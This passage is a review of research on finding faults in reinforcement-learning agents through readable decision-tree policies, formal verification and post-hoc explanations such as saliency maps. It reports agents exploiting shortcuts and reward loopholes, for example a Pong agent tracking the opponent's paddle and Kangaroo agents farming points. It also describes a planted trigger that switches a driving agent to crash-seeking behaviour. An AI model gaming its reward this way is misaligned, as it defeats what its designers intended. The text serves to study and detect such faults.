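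| Policy | Time per state | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER tree, 769 nodes | under 3 seconds | 0.00001 |
| DAgger tree, 7,967 nodes | 36 to 40 seconds | not given |
| Network, checked with Reluplex | 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds; one timeout after an hour | 0.1 |

The advantage of trees depends on their size. A robust policy can still play badly, since one that always moves the paddle up would be perfectly robust but would lose.

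These timings date from 2018, and researchers have since developed ways to verify more than the robustness of single decisions. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) deals with policies that choose actions partly at random, and aims to prove that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps stays below a limit, whatever the starting state. Farooq and Iqbal cite two more recent tools, COOL-MC and VERINTER, that query the network directly and so avoid any error from copying it into a tree. Both tools handle only one agent, and Farooq and Iqbal still consider direct verification infeasible for teams of communicating agents. The 2018 figures are therefore a poor guide to the current gap for a single small network.

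### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

A person reading a policy may notice a problem that a solver would miss because nobody had written down the property to check. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe a case in Atari Pong. They built agents called SCoBots, which process the game in readable stages. The first stage lists the objects on the screen, and the second calculates relations between them, such as the vertical distance between the two paddles. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and VIPER then distils it into a tree.

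When the researchers followed the tree's path for one moment in Pong, they saw that the agent's choice depended on the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's. The agent seemed to be largely ignoring the ball. They then found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the two heights was 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been the more reliable guide to where the ball was.

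To test this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The scores of both the SCoBot and neural policies that played from the screen image fell to the level of random play. The shortcut was therefore not just an error in copying a network into a tree, as the fault in toy Pong may have been.

Hiding the opponent removes an input, which could lower an agent's performance for other reasons. A second variant avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but freezing it while the ball travels towards the agent. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) describe this variant in detail in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* and report that changing the opponent's behaviour also lowers performance.

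To correct this, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent, so it had to use the ball. The new agent could play whether or not the opponent was visible. In the original game, its average score was 17.5, compared with 17.2 for the SCoBot that saw the opponent, 16.4 for the neural policy and −20.7 for random play.

Ordinary testing missed the problem because the agent that watched its opponent and the agent that watched the ball had almost the same scores. A formal proof could have missed it too. If the model of the game included the opponent's usual behaviour, the opponent's paddle would show where the ball was, and it could be possible to prove that the agent wins.

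*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already raised the possibility of this problem, which Delfosse and colleagues call previously unknown. Agents learned a custom version of Pong against an opponent that either always followed the ball, as in the Atari game, or moved at random while the ball was travelling away from it. Agents did better in training against the ball-following opponent, and the researchers suspected that these agents were using its paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position. Reading the SCoBot's tree provided more direct evidence for this suspicion.

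Reading was less important for the other faults that Delfosse and colleagues corrected, because anyone watching the agents could have seen that something was wrong. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive young kangaroo, but agents earned more by staying on the bottom floor and punching monkeys. An extra reward for moving towards the young kangaroo solved this. In Skiing, an extra reward based on the distance to the flags produced an agent that stopped between them, so the researchers added another reward for speed.

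A readable policy can also keep shortcuts that nobody has noticed. Blüml and colleagues tested agents on altered Atari games, most of which were no harder for people than the originals. SCoBots lost about 20% of their performance overall, the smallest loss of any type of agent, and less than 30% on 9 of 15 games. But they did much worse on many games in which the gameplay had changed, not just the colours. Their trees could be read, but someone would still have had to look for each shortcut and recognise it.

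### Following the wall to the goal

Marton and colleagues found a similar fault in a SYMPOL tree for DistShift, a small grid world in which the agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree's average score was 0.94 and a neural network's was 0.95, so the fault was not visible in the scores.

Each test in the tree checks whether a particular object is in one of the nearby cells. Marton and colleagues read the tests and saw that the agent had learned not to step into lava and to keep an empty cell on its left, which made it follow the wall. It had not learned to go around lava or look for the goal, but following the wall happened to lead to the right corner.

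Marton and colleagues confirmed this by moving the goal and the lava, after which the agent got stuck. Neural policies failed in the same way. The researchers then trained a new tree with the goal and lava in random positions. It learned to recognise the goal and walk into it, and it solved the altered grids.

In this case, the researchers could predict from reading the policy which change would break it. They argue that finding the same fault in a network would require a separate explanation method or complex test cases. But moving the goal is a simple test, and the designers of DistShift built that environment to check for this type of failure, so the researchers knew what kind of fault to expect. It would be harder to notice such a fault in an unfamiliar task or in a tree with hundreds of conditions.

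### Proofs about trees too large to read

Marton and colleagues point out that VIPER's trees of about 1,000 nodes are better suited to systematic verification than to interpretation. A solver can work through thousands of tests if each is simple, but a person loses track of the tree much sooner.

Farooq and Iqbal checked decision trees that control five drones, which have 200 steps to capture three targets on a 20×20 grid. Each tree has about 1,800 tests. They translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in a system with some randomness. They set required probabilities for 18 properties: five for safety, six for progress and seven for cooperation. The drones met 16 of them. The table shows all the safety results and the two failures.

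| Property | Calculated probability | Required |
|---|---|---|
| Drones collide | 0.3% | at most 1% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | at most 5% |
| Drones always keep a minimum distance | 97.2% | at least 95% |
| Drones reach a deadlock | 0.8% | at most 2% |
| Drones always stay in contact | 94.3% | at least 90% |
| Drones capture all targets within 200 steps | 43.8% (failed) | at least 50% |
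| Drones take on different roles | 68.8% (failed) | at least 75% |

The trees helped explain the second failure. Where they affect roles, they most often test the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones within communication range. No feature recorded which drone was responsible for which target, so the drones divided the work only when circumstances happened to favour it.

These results don't prove anything about the neural policies. They don't strictly cover the trees either, because the model adds some randomness. If 94% of the examples in a leaf have the same action, the modelled drone takes that action 94% of the time and a random one otherwise. PRISM checks for collisions between two drones at a time, and the model represents the others by statistics from 1,000 simulated episodes. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge they can't guarantee that these approximations are conservative.

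They did derive a limit on how much worse the networks could be. The probability of a bad event under the networks is at most

p + Hε,

where p is the probability calculated for the trees, H is the number of steps, and ε is the share of actions on which tree and network disagree. With p = 0.003, H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the limit is about 4.2, or 420%. This is useless, as Farooq and Iqbal point out, because no probability can exceed 100%. To guarantee a collision risk below 1%, the trees could differ from the networks in only about one action in 29,000.

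The evidence about the networks therefore comes from simulation. In 10,000 episodes, drones controlled by the networks collided 0.2% of the time, close to the 0.3% calculated for the trees. The rates may be close partly because only 7% of the disagreements between trees and networks happened when drones were close to colliding. The rates of capturing all the targets differed more, at 48.2% for the networks and 43.8% for the trees.

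The safety margin is also less certain than Farooq and Iqbal suggest. They calculate the total risk of a collision by adding up the risks for every pair of drones, which gives 0.41% for seven drones (21 pairs). They estimate that each pair's figure could be off by up to 0.08 percentage points, or 1.68 points in all, and write that the total would still be well below the 1% limit. But adding 1.68 points to 0.41% gives about 2.1%, which is over the limit. The true risk is probably low, since their simulations gave 0.38%.

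To help people inspect the drones' behaviour, Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting the parts of a tree that lead to collision-prone leaves. Each part has only 8 to 15 nodes, so a person could read it and judge whether the drone reacts sensibly when another comes close, but not how it behaves at other times.

Even a correct proof covers only the properties and conditions that someone has written down. Farooq and Iqbal assume that the drones start at random positions on the grid, and they warn that the risks could differ if the drones start close together. The list of properties also needs checking. The drones met a property that requires at least a 70% chance of capturing three or more targets, but reached only 43.8% on one that requires a 50% chance of capturing all the targets within 200 steps. There are only three targets and every episode lasts at most 200 steps, so the two formulas appear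 to describe the same event. Either the model's definitions differ from the published list, or one of the results is wrong.

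## How well do post-hoc explanations expose failures?

The researchers who found the faults in the Pong and DistShift agents could read or formally check those agents' policies. For some agents, such as the walking robot, researchers have not distilled a tree that performs nearly as well as the network. Post-hoc explanation works on these agents too, and it doesn't reduce return, because the network still chooses the actions. But post-hoc explanations can be wrong about the network, so someone looking for failures may miss a real one or investigate one that doesn't exist.

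### Blurring parts of the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, make a saliency map by blurring a small patch of the screen and running the network again. If the patch contains the ball, the blur makes the ball's position less certain. They give each patch the score

S = ½ ‖u − u′‖²,

where u is the list of raw action scores that the network computes from the original image, and u′ is the same list for the blurred image. The network turns these scores into probabilities to choose an action. Greydanus and colleagues blur a patch every five pixels, so an image of 80×80 pixels takes about 256 extra runs. A second map shows which patches affect the network's estimate of its future reward.

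Suppose the scores for three actions are 2, 1 and 0, and blurring the ball changes them to 1, 1 and 2. The saliency of that patch is ½ (1 + 0 + 4) = 2.5. The formula squares the changes and adds them up, so the map doesn't show which scores the ball raises or lowers. It can also highlight a patch that has no effect on the decision. If a blur raises all three scores by 1, the saliency is 1.5, but the action probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the differences between the scores.

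Greydanus and colleagues tested whether saliency maps could expose a bad strategy by deliberately inducing one. They trained agents to copy an expert player and added a few pixels at the top of the screen that revealed the expert's next action. Control agents saw random pixels there instead. Both kinds of agent reached at least human level, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly between the two kinds of agent in all three games tested.

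They also asked 31 students to compare one agent of each kind in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. After watching plain videos, 35.5% correctly chose the control agent as the more robust one, and this rose to 58.1% after they watched the same videos with saliency maps. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so a second viewing may also have helped, but participants generally wrote that they had changed their minds because the other agent was focusing on the coloured dots.

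The maps also helped the researchers find a possible fault that nobody had planted. Several weak Ms. Pac-Man agents seemed to follow the corridors they had already emptied and to ignore the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the reward, and they noticed that the agent lost no points when a ghost caught it. They suggested that the agent therefore had too little reason to learn to avoid ghosts, but they left using such findings to improve agents to future work.

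A saliency map can fit more than one explanation of an agent's behavior. Greydanus and colleagues studied a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. As the agent prepared its winning shot, the map highlighted the agent's paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that works against this predictable opponent. But the network had a memory, and they made the map by blurring only the current frame, so the agent might have been following the ball from earlier frames. They could have tested their explanation by changing how the opponent behaves, as Delfosse and colleagues later did with other Pong agents.

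### Changing the game to check the map

Untested explanations of this kind were common. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps, all from 11 papers. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. For one of the three, that evidence was more saliency maps from other runs of the game.

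Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own, using versions of two Atari games that let them move objects and change other parts of the state. Moving an object produces a normal screen, so the network's response is easier to interpret than its response to a blur, which produces an image the game would never show.

The first claim was that an agent playing Breakout had learned to aim at tunnels. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the bricks and bounce the ball behind the wall, and the saliency map highlighted the tunnel. If the claim were right, the highlight should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved the bricks sideways. Instead, its strength depended on where the tunnel was, and mirroring the screen produced a different pattern. The agent may still have aimed at tunnels in the usual place, but the map was poor evidence that it had learned a general rule.

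The other two claims were about Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. Enemies close to the player seemed to light up more on the maps than distant ones. When the researchers measured this over 1,000 frames, they found at most a weak relationship, and its direction differed between enemies. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on how much they lit up, with correlations between −0.063 and 0.039. Someone who trusted their first impression of the maps would have concluded that the agent watches for nearby enemies, which the data didn't support.

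The map of Amidar also highlighted the score display, often as strongly as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed number in four ways, such as resetting it to zero every few steps or making it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less reward, usually because it died earlier. The displayed score should not affect how to play, so the map had pointed to a real weakness. But the highlight looked much the same under all four changes, although some did far more harm than others. The map didn't show how the agent used the number or how badly it would fail without it.

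Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring but not for explaining. The maps can still help find failures, because researchers can use them to decide what to change in the game and then test whether the agent fails in the changed version. However, Atrey and colleagues tested only one agent per game, and they describe their choice of agent as arbitrary.

Later work has examined the maps themselves. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares methods that, like blurring, alter parts of the image. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (2021), Huber, Weitz and colleagues checked a method that instead traces an action's value back through the network layer by layer. They replaced the learned weights with random ones, starting from the output, and measured how much the maps changed. If a map reflects what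 the network has learned, it should change when those weights are replaced.

The maps did change, but they weren't sensitive enough to the last layers, which turn what the network has detected into a value for each action, so they don't distinguish well between actions. Rudin raised the same problem with her example of the husky and the flute. A map that looks much the same for braking and accelerating is of little help to someone investigating a crash.

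### Choosing which moments to show

A saliency map explains one moment, so someone still has to decide which moments are worth looking at. HIGHLIGHTS, the method that Septon and colleagues combined with reward bars, ranks states by

I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a),

the gap between the best and the worst action. If the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this is the same as the weight that VIPER uses to choose its training examples.

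HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent many times and keeps the states with the largest gaps, along with some steps before and after each. In the original experiments, it picked five 40-step clips from 50 runs. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps whichever has the larger gap, so the five clips are less likely to all show the same kind of moment.

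Huber and colleagues had to change the formula for a state's importance in Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions. Two of their three agents were biased against certain actions, so the Q-values for those actions could be arbitrarily low and make an ordinary state look critical. Their new formula uses the gap between the best and second-best actions rather than the best and worst. But it can underrate a state whose best actions are interchangeable. Suppose moving left is worth 100, moving diagonally up and left is worth 99, and moving right is worth 0. The original formula gives this state an importance of 100, but the new one gives it only 1, even though moving right would be far worse than the other two moves.

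They tested the summaries on 133 people recruited online. One agent had trained on the normal game score, one had earned rewards only for eating power pills, and one had received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. About half of the participants saw clips that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had chosen, and the rest saw clips from random moments. About half of each group also saw saliency maps over the video. Participants described each agent's strategy, picked the objects that mattered most to it, and chose which of two agents they would want to play for them.

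Choosing the clips well helped participants more than adding saliency maps did. Participants who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were significantly better at picking the important objects than those who saw random clips, with or without maps. Among participants who saw no maps, they were also significantly better at choosing the stronger agent. Huber and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding the maps, only weaker signs that they helped people describe strategies with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and choose between agents with random clips. Most participants didn't mention the maps when they justified their answers, and one wasn't sure whether it was better for an agent to look around the board or to focus on a small area.

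### Failures that never make the summary

Choosing the stronger of two agents is easier than finding out where the stronger one fails. HIGHLIGHTS can only show states that the agent visits, and Huber and colleagues selected their clips from recordings of 10,000 steps per agent. A failure that happened on average once in 100,000 steps would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in such a recording. Even then, it would get into the summary only if it had one of the largest gaps in Q-values.

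The ranking depends on the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong in exactly the states where it fails. On a cloudy day, the car that judges distance by shadows may assign almost the same value to braking and to driving on just before a collision, so HIGHLIGHTS would rank the moment as unimportant. The method is better at showing how an agent handles dangers it recognises.

EDGE, a method from 2021, starts from the outcome of an episode instead. According to the survey by Milani, Topin and colleagues, it learns which time steps contributed to the final reward, so researchers can look for the policy's errors there. A collision that the agent didn't predict still lowers the final reward, so EDGE can highlight the steps before it. But EDGE needs a recorded episode with such a collision, and a step that predicts a bad outcome may not have caused it. Replaying the episode with a different action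 at that step would better test whether it did.

Researchers can also study what the network has learned to detect, without waiting for a failure. In 2020, Jacob Hilton and colleagues studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game. They found features inside its network that responded to coins, enemies and other objects, then edited the weights to make the agent blind to particular hazards. The edited agent failed more often at those hazards. This is stronger evidence than an untested saliency map, because the researchers used the explanation to predict the effect of changing the network, and the prediction was correct.

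How people use an explanation may matter too. In After-Action Review for AI, which is adapted from a military debriefing procedure, people work through what they expected the agent to do, what it did and why. In an experiment published in 2022, people who followed the procedure found more of an agent's faults than people who didn't.

### Comparing one policy with another

People often explain a choice by comparing it with what someone expected. Explaining a policy this way could make the explanation much shorter, because it only has to cover the states where the agent departs from a policy the reader already knows. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested this idea in a 20×20 grid maze.

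Participants first memorised the policy of a player named Alice, who goes up in one half of the maze, down in the other, and stays put if something blocks her way. They then used a decision tree to predict the moves of another agent. Complete trees had an action in every leaf, while contrastive trees had a reference to Alice's policy in some leaves. Small trees had four or five leaves and large ones had nine or ten.

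Participants answered significantly faster with the complete tree when both trees were large or when only the contrastive tree was large. Speed didn't differ significantly when the contrastive tree was smaller, and accuracy didn't differ significantly in any condition. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's policy in mind may have taken extra effort. All the trees matched the agent's policy in at least 99% of sampled states, so the study measured how easy accurate explanations are to use, not how people cope with wrong ones. It also excluded 36 of 87 people for failing the practice questions, so many people may find even small trees hard to follow.

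People have less to remember when they compare two policies on the same screen. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 participants corrected an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid and had to avoid lava. After each of five rounds, the system proposed a new policy that agreed better with their corrections but was not necessarily an improvement. Most participants watched the old and new policies side by side and then decided whether to accept the change.

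One group watched the old and new policies on the board where they had given their corrections. Another watched them on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. When the new policy was worse on average across 18 boards, the second group made the right choice 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the first, which is worse than chance. The first group was better at judging whether a helpful change had improved play on the board they had seen. They also agreed more strongly that the demonstration showed how their feedback had changed the agent, even though they were worse at spotting harmful updates.

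This is some of the best evidence that a post-hoc method can help people detect a worse policy, but the system had to score both policies with the exact reward to find the most revealing board. It could have used the same scores to tell participants which policy was better on average. Demonstrations would be more valuable when people know what they want but can't write it down as a reward. The system would then need another way to choose the board.

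### Explanations written by language models

Some researchers ask a language model to explain an agent's behaviour in free text, but these explanations are hard to check automatically. Milani, Topin and colleagues warned in 2022 that a plausible explanation can increase trust in an agent even when it is unrelated to how the agent decides.

Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, looked for this problem in three language models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2. The models explained 47 failures in FrozenLake and 44 in lunar lander. For lunar lander, they received the last 50 steps of each episode as a list of states, actions and rewards. Adding the full task documentation to the prompt made the explanations worse on average, mainly because they became less concise and followed the instructions less closely.

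Lunar lander is so widely used that a language model could list the usual reasons for a crash without using the data. The researchers therefore removed the task's name from the prompt and reversed the order of the numbers in each state. Explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 then became less correct, which suggests that these models had relied partly on prior knowledge of the task. Explanations from DeepSeek-R1 became more correct. The differences were modest, and the researchers note that such small changes to the prompt may not have hidden the task completely.

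The disguised explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 also scored as more concise and at least as helpful, even though they were less often right, so someone who judged them by their clarity would have been misled. These scores need some caution as well, because GPT-5 graded all the explanations, including its own. One of the researchers reviewed its grades and found them mostly reliable, but the study didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone understand the agents.

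The language models received information about the agent's behavior but not about the network that chose its actions. Their explanations could describe the lander tilting and falling too fast while its main engine fired, but any reason they gave for the network firing the engine was a guess. The researchers had also picked out the failures beforehand, so the results don't show whether a language model can find them. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues cite earlier work by Dennis Gross and Helge Spieker in which a formal analysis of the policy comes first, and a language model then explains which actions the agent should have taken in safety-critical states.

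## Which approach helps people more when the two are compared?

A brief literature search found no experiment in which some people looked for faults in a readable policy and others looked for faults in an equally good neural policy with post-hoc explanations. Such an experiment would compare the two approaches directly. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which people used explanations to find or repair an agent's faults, and reports that none of them compared several methods on the same controlled set of faults.

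The closest studies test one post-hoc method at a time. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), non-experts had to pick the flawed one of two Space Invaders agents. The flawed agent couldn't see its own ship's position. According to Rachum and colleagues, counterfactual explanations raised the share of people who identified the flaw from 57% to 90%. In the *ACTER* user study, however, explanations that showed how different actions could have prevented a failure were no better at helping people identify and correct it than explanations that only pointed out the actions responsible.

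Readable policies have had even less testing of this kind. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that earlier work claimed decision-tree policies were easier to understand than black boxes but ran no experiments with people. Two later studies tested readable policies on people, but neither included a fault-finding task.

### A tree, a rule list and a simplified network

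Silva and colleagues gave 15 people three policies for cart-pole: a decision tree, a rule list and a simplified neural network. A rule list is a tree in which each test either gives an action or leads to the next test. For each policy, participants worked out by hand what the agent would do in each of five states. They then rated how easy the policy was to understand and use.

Participants rated the tree and the rule list higher than the network and finished faster with both (p < 0.0001 for each comparison). The paper doesn't report how often participants named the right action, so it doesn't show whether the faster answers were also more accurate.

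The network was unusually simple. It had no hidden layers, so it only calculated weighted sums of the inputs, and Silva and colleagues reduced its weights to binary values to make the arithmetic less frustrating. When participants saw the original network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it. The experiment therefore probably understates how much easier a small tree is to work through than an ordinary network.

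But people normally examine a network by running it and watching what it does, or by using a post-hoc explanation. Participants could do neither and had to work through the network by hand. The result supports the claim that small trees are easier to simulate, but being able to simulate a policy is only part of what someone needs to find a fault in it.

### One driving policy in four formats

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, ran a larger study with 231 people recruited online. Each participant received the same policy for a simulated car on a three-lane highway in one of four formats: a decision tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented version of that text, or a program made of if-else statements. A person had specified the policy, which was a full tree of depth three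 with seven tests and eight leaves.

Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car. They then watched four clips of eight seconds each and chose what the car would do next from five options, such as moving right and speeding up. Afterwards they received the policy in their assigned format and answered the same four questions again. The researchers scored the improvement as

score = Σ c_after δ_after − Σ c_before δ_before,

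where δ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the participant's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. Suppose someone first gets two answers right and two wrong, all with a confidence of 0.6. Their total is 0. With the policy in front of them, they get three right at 0.8 and one wrong at 0.4, for a total of 2.0, so their score is 2.0.

People given the tree answered about 1.1 more of the four questions correctly than people given the basic text, and about 1.3 more than people given the simplified text. On the confidence-weighted measure, people given the tree scored 2.5 points higher than those given the simplified text, and people given the program scored 1.4 points higher than the same simplified-text group.

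Participants rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than either the tree or the program, although it helped them less in predicting the car. A developer who chose a format based on these ratings would have picked one of the worst for that task. Participants also found the program harder to use than any other format. Trust didn't differ significantly between formats.

Participants with little computer science experience did better with the simplified text, relative to the tree or the program, than more experienced participants did. One participant said the program made them second-guess their first answer. Only 46 participants reported any computer science experience, and they rated it themselves, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Still, an engineer's success with a tree is weak evidence that an operator without programming experience would do as well.

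All four formats described the policy completely and correctly, so the study helps someone decide how to present a readable policy. It did not include a neural policy for comparison.

### Predicting an action is not finding a fault

In the driving study, half of the participants first watched a video in which the car crashed, and the other half watched it reach a finish line. The same policy drove the car in both videos, so all participants later had the complete rules of a car that could crash. Tambwekar and Gombolay found that seeing the crash changed participants' attitudes but not their prediction scores. They did not ask which test or leaf had caused the crash, or how to prevent it.

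Finding a fault in a policy takes more than predicting its action in a state that someone else has chosen. A person also has to decide which states to examine and judge whether the action in each is a good one. Someone could predict every move of the wall-following agent in DistShift on its training grid without realising that it would get stuck if the goal moved. And if a policy fails in 1% of situations, someone who watches four randomly chosen clips has about a 96% chance of not seeing it fail.

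In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) call for measures based on what people can do with an explanation, because ratings only record opinions. For debugging, they propose testing whether people can predict the agent's next actions, its overall goal, its next sub-goal, or what change to a state would make it act differently. They also suggest recording how long people take, though this measure is very noisy.

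They warn that people may be able to guess the next action, and that a single action explains little when an episode lasts thousands of steps. They also point out that a tree has an advantage on this measure because people can work through it in their heads. A comparison based only on predicting actions would therefore favour readable policies.

An experiment with post-hoc explanations shows that one action may reveal little about an agent's goal. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained Ms. Pac-Man agents to pursue four goals: eating dots, eating power pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. They showed 100 people an explanation of an agent's decision and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

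| Explanation | Correct goal |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

People who were told the next action already had the answer to a next-action question, but they did little better than chance at identifying the goal. They were also less accurate when they felt more confident. For all four explanations, people's ratings of how well they understood the explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. Tambwekar and Gombolay found the same gap between opinion and performance with readable policies.

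Identifying an agent's goal is closer to debugging, since an agent that is trying to lose a life has an obvious fault. But participants chose from a list of four goals, which a developer who doesn't know what is wrong would not have.

### When a clear model made mistakes harder to notice

The best evidence that a model's readability can hinder the people using it comes from outside reinforcement learning. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model.

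The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups of about 250. Four groups each saw a model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, with its formula either shown or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Both models gave the same price for every apartment in the test, so only the presentation differed. Everyone could see all eight features of each apartment.

After ten practice apartments, participants estimated the prices of twelve more. For each one, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction and then gave their own estimate. The last two apartments were unusual. One had three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model priced it far too high because it added a fixed amount for each bathroom regardless of the apartment's size.

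Participants who saw the formula with two features were best at guessing the model's answers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected that seeing a formula would also help people notice and correct the model's large errors. Instead, participants who saw either formula did this worse than those who saw none, even though the formula on their screen contained the reason for the mistake.

The later experiments suggest a reason for this result. It held when the researchers scaled the prices down to typical US levels, but disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants made their own estimate before they saw the model. In the fourth, participants no longer had to guess the model's answer, and those who saw a formula again noticed fewer errors. That difference disappeared when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual. The researchers think that the details of the formula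 overloaded people and distracted them from the apartment itself.

Something similar could happen to a person who supervises an agent with its decision tree on the screen. They might check that the agent followed the tree correctly and overlook a car stopped ahead. If so, it would help if the supervisor decided what the agent should do and only then looked at the tree, and if the system flagged states that were rare in training.

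The result carries over less well to an engineer who inspects a policy before anyone uses it. The participants were laypeople, they saw a weighted sum rather than a tree, and they had to judge individual apartments rather than search the formula for weaknesses. They could also judge each price on its own, whereas a policy's bad action may look fine until its consequences appear many steps later, so checking one decision at a time may not be enough. The groups without a formula had no post-hoc explanation either. The experiments therefore show that transparency can do harm compared with no explanation, but not that saliency maps or summaries would do better.

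### What gets in the way of a comparison

The existing studies used small tasks, which suit readable policies best. A decision tree for cart-pole fits on one screen, but Ringer and Tokic note that trees extracted from networks often remain too large for people to understand reliably. A study that used only small trees would provide little evidence about walking robots, for which researchers have struggled to find a small tree that performs well.

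The policies' inputs can also decide the result of a comparison. In the Atari studies, trees were readable because another program supplied the positions of objects. If one group reads a tree that tests "distance to the ball" while another looks at saliency maps over raw pixels, the experiment partly compares named objects with pixels, so both policies should have the same inputs.

Unequal returns also skew the comparison, because in a search for faults the weaker policy would fail more often, and people could find its faults more easily just by watching. In Silva and colleagues' study, the tree earned a return of 499.5 and the rule list 414.4, and these figures don't cover the simplified network that participants saw.

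The researchers who found faults by reading trees had often built the agents themselves and knew what kind of shortcut to expect. Even the participants in the driving study knew how a car should behave, which is why Tambwekar and Gombolay chose that task. People may find it much harder to recognise a bad action in a power grid or a chemical plant.

### How a fair test could work

A fair experiment would begin with a task in which a small tree and a network have the same inputs and earn about the same return. Researchers would then plant known faults in both. *ASQ-IT* (2023) describes one way to do this. Its faulty driving agent combined an ordinary agent with one that tried to hit other cars, and a trigger, such as being in a certain lane below another car, switched control from the first to the second.

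If researchers added such a switch to a tree by hand, it might stand out as an odd branch. They could instead train a faulty network, distil it into a tree, and check that both fail in the same situations about equally often. Rachum and colleagues list faults that would suit this approach, including one produced by training an agent with a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99. A 10-point treasure five steps away is worth only about 0.02 to that agent, so it takes a one-point treasure nearby instead.

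Some of the faults should be hard to see in the policy itself. For example, Rachum and colleagues also propose a cooling system whose temperature sensor reads 5°C too high. Every test in a decision tree for that system could look sensible, because the fault is in the sensor reading the tree receives.

Participants would then work in three groups with equal time, including the time to learn how to use their tools:

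| Group | What people receive |
|---|---|
| Testing alone | A simulator in which they can run the policy from any state |
| Post-hoc explanation | The same simulator, with explanations of the neural policy |
| Readable policy | The same simulator, with the complete tree |

In the group that only tests the policy, half the people should test the tree and half the network, without knowing which they have. This would show whether faults are easier to trigger in one policy than in the other. The group is also needed because running the policy may be enough to find many faults. In DistShift, for example, moving the goal would have been enough to reveal the fault.

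Participants could report a fault by submitting a starting state from which they expect the policy to fail. The simulator could then check it, so no judge would have to decide whether a written description is close enough. The researchers should also record people's first guesses. According to Rachum and colleagues, people who used ASQ-IT to ask questions about an agent's behaviour started with fewer correct guesses than people who watched a fixed summary. They did better only after testing their guesses.

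Some of the policies should have no planted fault, so that the researchers can count false alarms. Suppose two groups each examine ten faulty policies and ten sound ones. The first group reports faults in nine of the faulty policies and seven of the sound ones, while the second reports faults in seven of the faulty policies and one of the sound ones. The first group found more faults, but seven of its 16 reports were wrong, compared with one of eight for the second group.

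The study would also need far more than 15 people. If 60% of participants found a fault by testing alone and 75% found it with a tree, researchers would need about 150 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming each person examined one policy. The sample should include both programmers and people without programming experience, because background mattered so much in the driving study.

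Rachum and colleagues have proposed a benchmark, EvalXRL, that has several of these features but replaces the people with a language model that writes code. The model receives a broken agent and one explanation method, and tries to repair the agent. Its score is

(P_post − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken),

limited to between 0 and 1, where P is the agent's performance after the repair, before the repair, and without the fault. If the broken agent earns 2, the repaired one 8 and a sound one 10, the score is 0.75. If the language model reaches 0.60 without any explanation, the method gets credit for only the remaining 0.15. The researchers predict that at least one method will make repairs worse for some fault, because an explanation can draw attention to a symptom that is real but isn't the cause.

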